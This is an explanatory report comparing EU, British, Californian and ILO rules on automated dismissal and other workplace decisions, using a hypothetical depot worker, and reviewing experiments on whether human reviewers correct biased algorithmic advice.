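Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote its rules on automated decisions. The law itself now defines a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which would include the depot's weekly scores.

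The Act does not specify how much involvement is meaningful, though it lets ministers make regulations on this. In earlier guidance on AI and data protection, the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, said that reviewers need to weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, look at all the available input data and take other relevant factors into account. They also need the authority and competence to go against the recommendation.

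Britain has also made full automation easier to justify. Unless a decision uses sensitive data, an employer no longer needs one of the three exceptions. It must instead tell workers about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. An automated dismissal could comply with these data protection rules and still be unfair under ordinary employment law.

California's privacy agency finished its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. They cover technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

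- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

The rules apply to larger businesses, which must comply by 1 January 2027 if they already use such technology for significant decisions. Significant decisions include hiring, allocating work, setting pay and dismissing people. The business must notify workers in advance, explain its use of the technology if they ask and generally let them opt out. For a dismissal, it does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets the worker appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

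Earlier drafts would also have covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, including many systems that rank workers for a manager. The final version is easier for businesses to apply, but a worker loses its protection once a qualified person does a proper review, even if the software still heavily influences the decision.

### Three ways to dismiss the same ten workers

Suppose the depot could handle its weekly list in three ways. The software might dismiss all ten people automatically. A manager might select all ten names and approve the dismissals in bulk. Or a manager might spend an hour on each case, looking at the worker's assignments and hearing their explanation before deciding whether to keep them.

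| Process | EU | Britain | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Fully automated, and forbidden unless an exception applies | Fully automated, and allowed with safeguards unless it uses sensitive data | Covered by the rules: notice, explanation, and an opt-out or human appeal |
| Approved in bulk | Probably still fully automated | Probably no meaningful human involvement, so the same safeguards apply | Covered, because nobody analysed the output |
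| Investigated | Not fully automated, even if the manager agrees with the software | Meaningful human involvement | Not covered, if the manager meets all three requirements |

The bulk approval fails even if the manager has full authority to cross out a name, because the manager has no information that would justify doing so. If the system's log shows ten approvals in 40 seconds, it will be difficult to persuade a court that the manager considered anyone's case.

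The dismissal that followed an investigation is safer for the employer, and usually for the worker too, but it would not be safe if the investigation were only for show. If head office told the manager to dismiss at least nine of the ten every week, an hour's conversation with Ben would make little difference to the legal analysis, because the manager would lack real authority over most of the decisions.

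Many real processes probably fall somewhere between bulk approval and investigation. For example, a manager might spend six minutes on each worker, reading a breakdown of the score but speaking to nobody. This manager considers each case and has the power to change the decision, but never sees the most important evidence and rejects only one flag in 50. The Uber ruling suggests that a European court might well call this fully automated, though another court could reasonably disagree.

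### The incentive to add a reviewer

The easiest way for an employer to comply with Article 22 may be to do just enough human review to take a decision outside the article. An employer that openly automates dismissals must find an exception, provide safeguards and explain the logic. Those duties no longer apply if it adds a manager whose involvement a court accepts as meaningful.

Ben could be worse off as a result. Suppose a manager spends 20 minutes on his case, misses the heavy parcels and dismisses him. If a court accepted that review as meaningful, Ben would have no right under Article 22 to have another person look at the case, even though the software had put him on the list and supplied most of the evidence. He would have to rely on employment law or other parts of the GDPR, such as the duty to process data fairly and accurately.

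Courts and regulators look at what actually happened, so relying on a purely nominal reviewer is a risky defence. A court in Amsterdam treated Uber's decisions as fully automated despite its two reviewers, and in SCHUFA it was not enough that a bank employee could in theory have ignored the score. Employers still have an incentive to provide a mediocre reviewer, however. Experiments have separately tested whether even conscientious reviewers correct the software's mistakes.

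The British approach makes full automation lawful more often, so employers have less reason to pretend that a person decided. But it also lets them fully automate decisions where EU law would forbid it. Some laws on platform work address the same problem by requiring a human for certain decisions, however the employer reaches them.

### What a worker has to prove

Looking at the substance of human involvement helps a worker only if there is evidence of it. A dismissal letter is enough to show a decision with a serious effect. It is much harder to show that nobody meaningfully considered the case, because any review happened inside the company, which holds the records.

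The Amsterdam appeal court eased this problem by holding Uber's lack of evidence against the company. This is consistent with the GDPR's principle that an organisation must be able to demonstrate its compliance. A worker would still need to give the court some reason to doubt that a person decided. Signs might include a letter with no specific reasons, no conversation with the worker, or ten identical dismissals sent in the same minute. The employer would then have to show who reviewed the case, what they could see, whether they could change the result and perhaps how often they did so. Courts in other countries may divide the burden of proof differently.

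Workers often need to make an access request to find out how a decision was made. Under the GDPR, anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of their personal data, and the drivers suing Uber and Ola used this right to gather information for their claims. Ben could request his task records, his weekly scores and any notes the manager made about him. A lack of notes might suggest that the manager had little involvement in the decision.

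A complaint to a regulator requires less of the worker because the regulator can investigate the company, but it may take years. The case that led to the 2026 fine began with a French complaint in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers.

### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package intended to simplify EU digital law. The proposal would keep the three exceptions but rewrite the article as a list of conditions under which full automation is allowed. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticises this as a move away from the general ban.

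After SCHUFA, the change in structure might make little practical difference, since a decision outside the listed conditions would still be unlawful. The change to the contract exception matters more. At present, an employer may struggle to call automation necessary if a person could make the decision equally well. Under the Commission's text, automation could still count as necessary even if a person could make the decision.

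In a study for the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposal to past cases. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* reports their conclusion that Uber would have been in a stronger position, because it could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers. The depot would gain less. It could no longer lose simply because a manager had ten hours to spare, but it would still have to explain why its employment contracts required it to dismiss the slowest 5 per cent.

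The proposed change to Article 22 may not become law. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found that an early compromise text from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Neither Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* nor Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) lists Article 22 among the GDPR changes in that position. This fits EDRi's account of the earlier draft, although a summary could leave out a smaller amendment.

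According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, the Council agreed on its position before the European Parliament had adopted one, and once Parliament does, the two will have to negotiate a final text with the Commission. Until they agree, the current Article 22 and the court rulings on it remain the law. The AI part of the package has already passed. It delays the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those used to manage workers, until December 2027.

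The final rules on access requests could matter as much to workers as the wording of Article 22. Ponce Del Castillo and le Bonniec warn that the Commission's proposal would let employers resist requests made for purposes other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. The Council's version seems narrower. Lewis Silkin says an employer could treat a request as excessive if it could demonstrate "an abusive intention", such as when someone sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. A single request from Ben for his task records should not count as excessive under that version, but under the Commission's version the depot could object that he only wanted them to fight his dismissal.

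## Which decisions must a human being take?

Few laws require a human being to make an employment decision, and those that do mostly concern ending someone's work. In the EU, the Platform Work Directive requires a person to decide whether a platform restricts, suspends or closes a worker's account. From July 2027, California will forbid employers to discipline or dismiss people based on software alone. The European Parliament has asked for human decisions in more areas, including hiring and pay. For rotas, task assignments and performance targets, lawmakers have relied on weaker guarantees, such as a right to an explanation.

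Article 22 of the GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions, but it has exceptions, and a court may have to work out whether a decision's effects were serious enough for the article to apply. Reserved decisions are simpler, because the law specifies them and requires a human to take them.

### Five guarantees, from weakest to strongest

A law can protect the depot's workers from bad automated decisions in five main ways:

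1. **Notice** means that the employer tells workers it uses a system and what the system does. Ben would know that software scores him every week.
2. **Explanation** means that the employer tells a worker why a particular result came out as it did. Ben would learn that he scored badly because he completed only 52 tasks a day.
3. **Human review on request** means that a person re-examines a decision if the worker asks.
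4. **A reserved decision** is one that a person must take in the first place, even if the worker never asks.
5. **A ban** on certain data or uses means that the employer may not do something at all. The depot could not score Ben's mood from his voice, for example, however many managers checked the result.

This order reflects how much each guarantee depends on the worker taking action. Notice and explanation give Ben information, but he has to find a way to use it. A review can reverse his dismissal, but he has to know about it, ask for it and wait, perhaps without pay. Bans and rules that reserve decisions for a human also protect people who never complain.

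The order is only a rough guide to how well someone is protected. A thorough review two days after a dismissal could protect Ben better than a hurried signature before it. Bans are strong but narrow, since an employer that cannot use one kind of data can usually still use others.

### The Platform Work Directive, article by article

The European Union's Platform Work Directive uses all five guarantees. Its rules on algorithmic management cover self-employed people as well as employees, so a courier does not have to prove employee status before relying on them.

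Article 7 contains the bans. A platform's automated systems may not:

- process data on someone's emotional or psychological state
- process data about private conversations, including conversations with union representatives
- collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work
- use data to predict whether someone will exercise a fundamental right, such as joining a union
- infer sensitive facts such as ethnic origin, migration status, religion, disability, health or sexual orientation
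- identify someone by comparing their face or other biometric data with a database

The bans apply from the start of recruitment, and the article has no exception for consent or good intentions. For example, a platform could not analyse drivers' voices for signs of distress, even if only to offer them a break.

A rule can be harmful without doing anything on Article 7's list. Deliveroo's Italian ranking took points from riders who cancelled late, whatever the reason. It could do this without predicting a strike or inferring who belonged to a union, so Article 7 might not have stopped it.

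Articles 8 and 9 deal mainly with information. The platform must assess the risks to workers' data and ask for workers' views in the process. It must also give workers a document in plain language that covers what its systems monitor, which decisions those systems take or support, and the main factors in those decisions and their relative importance. Under this rule, Deliveroo would have had to tell its Italian riders how much their availability on weekend evenings counted in their ranking. The platform must give workers the information that affects them by their first working day, before any change to their working conditions and whenever they ask.

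Article 10 requires a platform to evaluate, at least every two years and with workers' representatives involved, how its systems' decisions affect people, including whether they are treated equally. The platform must have enough staff to do this, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. These staff are protected from dismissal and discipline for doing this job, which matters because an employer may resent someone who keeps overruling a profitable system. If they find a high risk of discrimination or a breach of someone's rights, the platform must prevent a repeat, by changing or abandoning the system if appropriate.

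If the depot were a platform, its software would flag workers for dismissal 1,040 times in the two years between evaluations. Article 10 requires platforms to oversee the effects of decisions in the meantime, but it does not specify how closely.

The last paragraph of Article 10 requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a person's contract or account, or any other decision "of equivalent detriment". Because this includes suspensions, a platform that suspected a driver of fraud at 3 a.m. would need someone on duty to block the account. That could be a burden for a small company, and a delay could be dangerous if a passenger had reported an assault. But a person could read a serious complaint and suspend the driver for a day within a few minutes.

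It is less clear what else counts as equivalent detriment. If software left a courier's account open but stopped sending orders, the courier would lose as much income as in a suspension, so there is a good case that a human should make that decision. Deliveroo's ranking moved riders from the first booking group to the second, which would be harder to classify.

The paragraph sets no standard for how carefully the human must consider the case. Article 10 requires the people who oversee the systems to have competence and authority, but does not expressly require the same of whoever closes an account. A platform might therefore argue that any employee's signature is enough. The Amsterdam court's treatment of Uber's reviewers under the GDPR suggests that judges would be sceptical of this argument. National laws could settle the question by setting the same standard for both roles.

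Article 11 gives people rights once the platform has made a decision:

- They can get an oral or written explanation of any decision that an automated decision-making system took or supported, and discuss it with a contact person who has the training and authority to do so.
- They must receive written reasons for the most serious decisions, such as closing an account or refusing to pay for completed work, no later than the day the decision takes effect.
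- If they ask for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks of receiving the request.
- If the decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it, or pay compensation if it cannot.

Read literally, the last two deadlines can require a platform to correct a mistake before it has to reply to the worker's request for a review. If a platform closes a courier's account on 1 March and the courier asks for a review on 11 March, the platform has until 25 March to reply but should have corrected any mistake by 15 March. National laws could avoid this by counting both periods from the request.

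Article 11, titled "Human review", does not require the reviewer to be someone other than the person who made the decision. Some self-employed people who count as "business users" under a separate EU law cannot use the article.

Data protection authorities enforce Articles 7 to 11 where those articles concern personal data. They can impose fines up to the GDPR maximum of €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

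### Which countries met the deadline

Most workers cannot use these rights yet, because each EU country must first write the Directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026). 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) lists the four as Italy, Slovakia, Estonia and Lithuania. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia already complied with parts of the Directive.

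Human Rights Watch (2026) counted eight countries, including Germany, that had not published a draft law by late November. The German government was working on one in May but did not plan to extend it beyond platforms, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive* (2026). The Greek government had sent parliament a bill that would require human oversight of significant employment decisions on platforms, according to Dnews' *Greece Moves to Rein In AI-Driven Workplace Decisions, Strengthen Gig Worker Rights*.

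A courier in a country that missed the deadline generally cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private company, though the GDPR still applies. The European Commission can take such a country to the Court of Justice. In 2025, the Court fined Germany €34 million for its delay in adopting a separate directive on whistle-blowers. Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments may be waiting in the hope that the EU will weaken the platform rules. Employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of those rules.

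In Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute is relaxed about delays in implementing the Directive in countries with recent or coming elections. She is more worried about Czechia, where she sees a serious risk that the government will use the Directive as a "Trojan horse" to reduce protection in other parts of employment law. The Directive says that countries may not use it to justify lowering the protection of platform workers, but that clause does not mention other workers, so it might not prevent such cuts.

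### The ILO's platform convention

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization adopted Convention No. 193. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls it the first global treaty to set binding labour standards for gig work. Like the Directive, the Convention covers platform workers whether or not they are employees, but its guarantees are weaker.

Under Article 13 of the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), platforms must tell workers, before they start, about automated systems that monitor or evaluate them or generate decisions about their work. They must also say how far these systems affect working conditions and access to work. Article 15 gives workers two further rights if they ask:

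- a written explanation of significant decisions that harm their working arrangements and access to work
- a review, "as appropriate", of decisions to withhold money they are owed, suspend or deactivate their account, or end their work with the platform

Countries must ensure "appropriate human involvement" in putting these rights into effect. This does not require a human to make the original decision. Software could close a courier's account, and a person would have to get involved only after the courier asked for an explanation or review.

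Article 15 also applies only to decisions that an automated system "generated", while the Directive includes decisions that a system only supported. If a manager closed an account because software recommended it, the platform could argue that Article 15 did not apply because the manager had generated the decision. Article 17 would still require countries to prohibit deactivations on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds, whether a person or a system made the decision.

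The Convention binds only countries that ratify it, and comes into force a year after the first two have registered their ratifications. It therefore cannot be in force anywhere before June 2027. A country that ratifies it may, after consulting employers and workers, still exclude limited categories of platforms or workers where "special problems of a substantial nature" arise. The Convention may make the most difference in countries that have no rules of this kind, because EU countries already have to adopt stronger ones.

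### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the company that supplies a high-risk system and the employer that uses it. Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capabilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

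Under Article 26, the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it may pose a serious risk. It must also inform workers before using a high-risk system at work, and tell people when such a system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Article 86 gives anyone seriously harmed by such a decision the right to an explanation of the system's role in it.

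None of these articles requires a human to make a decision. If the depot used a learned model to dismiss its ten lowest scorers, Article 14 would require that an overseer be able to cancel any dismissal, but not that the overseer consider each one. Dismissing people this way would probably break Article 22 of the GDPR, but not necessarily the oversight rules in the AI Act. The Act also gives the dismissed workers no right to a human review.

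Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act were due to apply to employment systems from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until December 2027. Since February 2025, the Act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The Platform Work Directive has no such exception and covers every kind of emotional data, so couriers have fuller protection in this area than office workers, who are covered only by the AI Act.

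### The European Parliament's longer list

The European Parliament's resolution of 17 December 2025 would reserve more decisions and protect every worker in the EU. A human being would always have to decide on:

- starting or ending someone's employment
- renewing or not renewing a contract
- any change in pay
- disciplinary action

Each of these decisions would also be subject to human review, so a person would consider the worker's case both before and after the decision.

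The rule on renewals would close a loophole. Without it, the depot could hire people on three-month contracts and let software decide whose to renew. It would rarely need to dismiss anyone, but Ben would still be out of work if his contract wasn't renewed.

A rule that a human must decide is harder to apply to hiring. If it covers rejections as well as job offers, an employer with 10,000 applicants would need people to consider every one, which would take about 333 hours at two minutes each. If it covers only offers, software could reject 9,980 applicants and leave a recruiter to choose among the remaining 20, so the rule would do little for most applicants. A workable law might let software apply simple requirements, such as a driving licence, but require a person to judge who would be good at the job.

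The words "any changes in remuneration" raise a similar problem. Suppose the depot pays a bonus that depends on each worker's weekly score. If every bonus is a change in pay, a manager has 200 decisions to make each week, which would take about 17 hours at five minutes each. Parliament may have meant only that a person should choose the formula, leaving the arithmetic to software. But then software could cut Ben's bonus every week because of his heavy parcels, without anyone looking at his case.

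Workers would have weaker rights over tasks, rotas and performance evaluations. They could ask for an explanation if a system had made or substantially influenced the decision, and for a review if they thought the decision infringed their rights. They or their representatives could also ask the employer to review a whole system if they had a justified concern about bias, faults or risks to health. A review of the whole system would suit Ben, because his problem is a pattern across hundreds of assignments.

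Parliament's bans go further than the Directive's. They cover data on workers' neurological states and cognitive activity, and location tracking beyond what a task strictly requires. They also cover biometric data in general, which would seem to rule out clocking in by fingerprint. Read literally, the ban on processing sensitive data would stop a payroll program from recording sick leave, so the Commission would have to draft it more narrowly.

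### The Quality Jobs Act

Parliament cannot propose EU laws itself, so its list can become law only if the Commission puts it forward. The Commission plans to deal with algorithmic management in its Quality Jobs Act, which would also cover subjects such as subcontracting and health and safety. In a first consultation, from December 2025 to January 2026, it heard from 12 trade union organisations and 22 employers' organisations. It opened the second on 20 July.

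Infobae's *Bruselas consulta a sindicatos y patronales sobre la futura Ley de Empleo* (2026) reports that the measures under study in July included transparency, limits on monitoring and human supervision of automated decisions. "Human supervision" could mean much less than Parliament asked for. A manager who watched a dashboard and could override the depot's software might count as supervising it, even if the software carried out most dismissals without anyone considering them.

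The Commission had not presented the Act by early December 2026, so there is no official proposal yet to compare with Parliament's list. Castania wrote in *In Europa serve un lavoro di qualità* that the Commission was preparing to present it that month.

The commissioner responsible, Roxana Mînzatu, has indicated that she wants binding law. At a conference in October, she said that guidance could be useful but that "rules are how we make sure that these rights remain a reality" (quoted in Alto Adige, *S&D Conference on Quality Jobs*, 2026). The centre-left group in Parliament, which hosted the conference, said that algorithms must not decide who loses their job.

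Any new rights are likely to take years to reach workers. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and national laws were due five years later. At the same pace, workers at an ordinary depot could expect new rights around the end of 2031.

### California's "No Robo Bosses Act"

California's legislature passed a first version of this law, SB 7, in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, citing the burden of having to notify workers before using a system, according to The Legal 500's *California Enacts SB 947* (2026). Legislators removed that duty, and Newsom signed the successor, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. It applies to employers from 1 July 2027.

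The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or recommendation, that helps or replaces human judgement. It excludes calculators and databases. Its duties depend on how heavily an employer relies on the output when it disciplines or dismisses someone:

| How far the employer relies on the software | What the law requires |
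|---|---|
| Solely | The employer may not make the decision this way |
| Primarily | A person must corroborate the decision, and the employer must tell the worker in writing that it relied on the system |
| Less than primarily | No corroboration or notice |

The person can corroborate a decision with the data behind the output or with other information, such as personnel files, witness interviews or a supervisor's evaluation. If they cannot corroborate the output, or find it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to discipline or dismiss the worker.

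The law does not define "primarily", as business groups that opposed it pointed out. Employers could exploit this gap. If the depot's manager wrote that Ben's score was one of four equally important factors, the depot might avoid both duties, even though the score was the only reason anyone had looked at him.

SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) questions whether a human has made the decision when the person who corroborates it uses the system's own numbers. Its example is an Amazon warehouse system that generated terminations unless a supervisor stepped in, although Amazon denied that an automatic system terminated anyone.

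The criticism is partly right. Ben did complete only 52 tasks a day, so a manager who checked his log would find support for the score. A manager who noticed the heavy parcels could call the score misleading, and the law would then forbid the depot to use it. But the law does not clearly require a manager to look for circumstances like these.

SB 947 does not cover hiring, pay, rotas or task assignments. The state privacy agency's rules do require larger businesses to give notice and explanations for many of these decisions. Newsom also signed AB 1883, which bans AI surveillance tools that infer employees' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems.

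SB 947 leaves out gig and app-based workers, so its scope is almost the reverse of the Platform Work Directive's. Once both laws are fully in force, app couriers in Paris and warehouse employees in Los Angeles will have specific protection against dismissal by software. Warehouse employees in Paris will have to rely on the GDPR and ordinary employment law.

### The rules compared

The table shows the strongest guarantee each set of rules offers for each decision. It leaves out bans on using certain data, which apply whatever the decision. "Review" means a review that the worker has to request.

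| Decision | Platform Work Directive | ILO Convention | AI Act, high-risk systems | Parliament's proposal | California's SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Notice | Notice | Explanation | Reserved | None |
| Suspending or ending someone's work | Reserved | Review | Explanation | Reserved | Human corroboration, if the employer relies primarily on software |
| A warning or other minor discipline | Review | Explanation, if significant | Explanation, if serious | Reserved | The same |
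| Changing rates of pay | Review | Possibly explanation | Explanation, if serious | Reserved | None |
| Rotas and task allocation | Review, if significant | Explanation, if significant | Explanation in some cases | Review | None |
| Setting targets | Notice, and review if significant | Notice | Usually none for the target itself | Explanation, if it affects evaluation | None |

The AI Act looks weak in this comparison because its main protection is oversight of the whole system. A good overseer could notice why workers like Ben score badly and have the scoring changed, but Articles 14 and 26 give workers no right to demand that the overseer investigate.

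### What software may still decide

Nobody has proposed that a human must decide every rota or task assignment. The Directive lets people question these decisions afterwards if the effect on them is significant. Questioning the assignment of a single parcel would waste everyone's time. A courier whose orders fell sharply would have a better case, but would need to persuade the platform that the change was a decision it had to explain.

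Automatic scheduling can also have the effect of a dismissal. Suppose the depot guaranteed its workers no minimum hours. Software could reduce Ben from 40 hours a week to eight without ending his contract, and he might have to look for another job. Under the Directive, a human might have to decide on a cut this severe, because it could count as equivalent to a suspension. Parliament would require a human to decide changes in pay, but the depot could say that it had changed only Ben's rota, since his hourly rate would be the same. SB 947 would probably not apply unless the cut was a form of discipline.

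Targets may matter most, because they affect how many workers' cases reach a human decision-maker. Imagine that the depot disciplined anyone who averaged fewer than 55 tasks a day, and that 20 of its 200 workers fell short. If software then raised the target to 60, 90 might fall short. Under Parliament's proposal, a manager would still have to decide each case, but would have much less time for each one.

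The Directive's one direct limit on targets is Article 12, which forbids platforms to use their systems in a way that puts "undue pressure" on platform workers or endangers their health. It applies whether a person or a program chose the target, but only to people in an employment relationship. Parliament recommends that employers everywhere assess undue pressure as a health and safety risk. A rule like this may be more useful to someone who has to meet a new target every day than a guarantee that a human will sign any warning for missing it.

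### The dispute over new legislation

Employers mainly object that another EU law would overlap with existing ones and cost too much. The employers' members of the European Economic and Social Committee argued in 2025 that the GDPR, the AI Act and employment law already apply to algorithmic management. Parliament accepted part of this argument. In its resolution, it noted that 64 per cent of small and medium-sized businesses regard red tape and regulatory obstacles as their biggest problem. It asked the Commission to avoid duplicating existing laws and to test the effects on competitiveness and small firms before proposing anything.

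Trade unions and labour lawyers reply that the existing laws leave out too many people. Social Europe argues that the Directive protects only platform workers, while the AI Act misses systems that do not count as AI. It wants the Quality Jobs Act to require risk assessments, ban intrusive surveillance and guarantee independent human review. It also wants employers to remain responsible for software they buy, so that a depot could not blame its supplier for a bad score. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* makes a related point about the ILO's convention, which covers only platforms, although most firms in the OECD's survey use algorithmic management.

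Whether the laws overlap depends on the system. The next table shows which special EU rules on automated decisions would apply if an ordinary depot dismissed Ben after December 2027.

| | Nobody considers his case | A manager investigates it properly |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed formula produces his score | GDPR, Article 22 | Neither |
| A learned model produces his score | GDPR, Article 22, and the AI Act | AI Act |

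If a machine-learning model dismissed Ben automatically, two EU laws would already apply, the GDPR and the AI Act. Employers can fairly complain that a third law, with its own notices and oversight duties, could well repeat them. But if a manager dismissed him after investigating a score from a fixed formula, neither law would give him a right to an explanation of the score or a human review of the decision. The GDPR's general rules would still apply, as would national employment law, which varies between countries. A new law could add these two rights without changing much for employers that already comply with the AI Act.

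The cost also depends on which guarantee a law uses, and the strongest is not always the most expensive. Reserving dismissals for a manager would take the depot about ten hours a week, and it would change little in a shop with eight employees, where the owner already decides whom to dismiss. Notices and explanations can cost more, since they may apply to every tool and to thousands of routine decisions. Newsom's choices in California fit this pattern. He vetoed the bill that required notice before an employer used a system and signed the one that required a human to check dismissals.

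## Does human review change the outcome?

A manager who reviews the parcel depot's weekly list of ten workers can clear someone the software flagged by mistake, but can also make new mistakes. In experiments, reviewers have often accepted a system's errors. Recruiters at a Danish job site corrected some errors, but managers and judges who overruled useful predictions mostly made worse decisions.

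A flag is wrong if a full investigation would clear the worker, as it would clear Ben once someone noticed his heavy parcels. If three of the ten weekly flags are wrong and the manager catches 20 per cent of wrong flags, the manager prevents an average of 0.6 wrong dismissals a week, and 2.4 remain. If the manager also reverses 5 per cent of the other seven, the depot keeps an average of 0.35 workers a week whom it had good reason to dismiss.

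Over a year, this review would prevent about 31 wrong dismissals, allow about 125 others and reverse about 18 correct flags. Saving 31 jobs is worth a good deal of a manager's time, but a wrongly flagged worker would still have a four-in-five chance of dismissal. These percentages are invented, and a real manager might do much better or worse.

### Why a reviewer may add little

One reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the bias persists with new AI tools and that its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result.

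*Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates two kinds of error from automation bias. People make errors of commission when they follow bad advice, such as a flag against Ben, and errors of omission when they miss a problem the system did not flag. For example, a depot worker who skips safety checks might have an excellent score, so a manager who looks only at the ten flagged workers would never consider that worker.

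Both errors may come from the way people divide their attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) attributes this explanation to Parasuraman and Manzey, who reviewed research on automation in aviation, medicine and the military in 2010. After a long run of correct flags, a manager with other work to do may stop checking closely and miss the next wrong one. The same paper warns that language models add to the problem because their fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible.

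Many reviewers also have too little time. In *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025), Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, says overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. The depot's manager could review the list in an hour by spending six minutes on each worker, but would then have no time to talk to any of them.

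More time helps little if the reviewer lacks the right information. In the OECD survey, 27 per cent of managers who used algorithmic management tools said they couldn't follow the logic of the tools' decisions or recommendations. A manager who doesn't know that the depot's score leaves out parcel weight has no reason to ask Ben what he was carrying.

A manager may also have targets to meet. If the manager's bonus depends on the depot's average number of tasks per hour, keeping Ben makes the bonus harder to earn as long as he gets the heavy parcels.

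Finally, overruling a system can be riskier for the reviewer than agreeing with it. A manager who dismisses a flagged worker can point to the score, but one who keeps the worker has only their own judgement to rely on if things go badly. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found evidence of a similar incentive among American judges deciding on bail, the conditions for releasing someone before trial. The judges received recommendations in only some cases. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright suggests that the recommendations reduced judges' liability for mistakes. At the depot, the software recommends the harsher option, so the same incentive would lead to more dismissals.

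### Choosing candidates with biased advice

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would correct racial bias in hiring advice. The study had usable data from 528 adults in the United States, recruited through an online panel. In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three candidates to interview.

Four of the five candidates were about equally qualified. Two were white men, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unsuitable, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him. In the remaining rounds, participants therefore chose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

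Each participant completed one round without advice and then three with simulated AI recommendations: one unbiased, one moderately biased and one severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on how real language models had ranked similar CVs. After exclusions, they analysed 1,526 rounds. The table shows their estimates for high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

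| Advice | Share of recommendations for white candidates | Rounds in which people chose two white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | None given | 49% |
| Unbiased | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately in favour of white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely in favour of white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

People followed moderately biased advice almost exactly and resisted severely biased advice only a little. Doubting the advice did not reliably stop them from following it. Participants who rated the recommendations as poor were still 44.6 per cent less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the advice was severely biased against those candidates than when they had no advice. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules calling for a human in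 the loop do not deal with this problem.

Advice probably had close to its strongest influence in this experiment. The candidates were so similar that participants had little else to base their choice on, and following the advice never meant choosing a worse candidate. Participants also had no money or professional reputation at stake. A recruiter who could see real differences between the candidates, and who expected to work with whoever got the job, might rely less on the advice.

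### Professionals who distrusted the advice

In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of them from the Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. For each of 12 pairs of applicants, participants chose which one to hire or lend to. The applicants differed in gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score.

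The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had done more sums correctly or returned more money.

About a third of the professionals had no AI advice. Another third had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate. The interface also showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade.

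Without advice, the professionals favoured women. The fair model's advice removed this preference, while the generic model's advice led them to favour men. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair model did not reduce discrimination by nationality. The warning and explanations were not enough to stop people from passing on the bias.

Even when the software graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice. They say they did not observe automation bias, where people follow such advice blindly. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either model.

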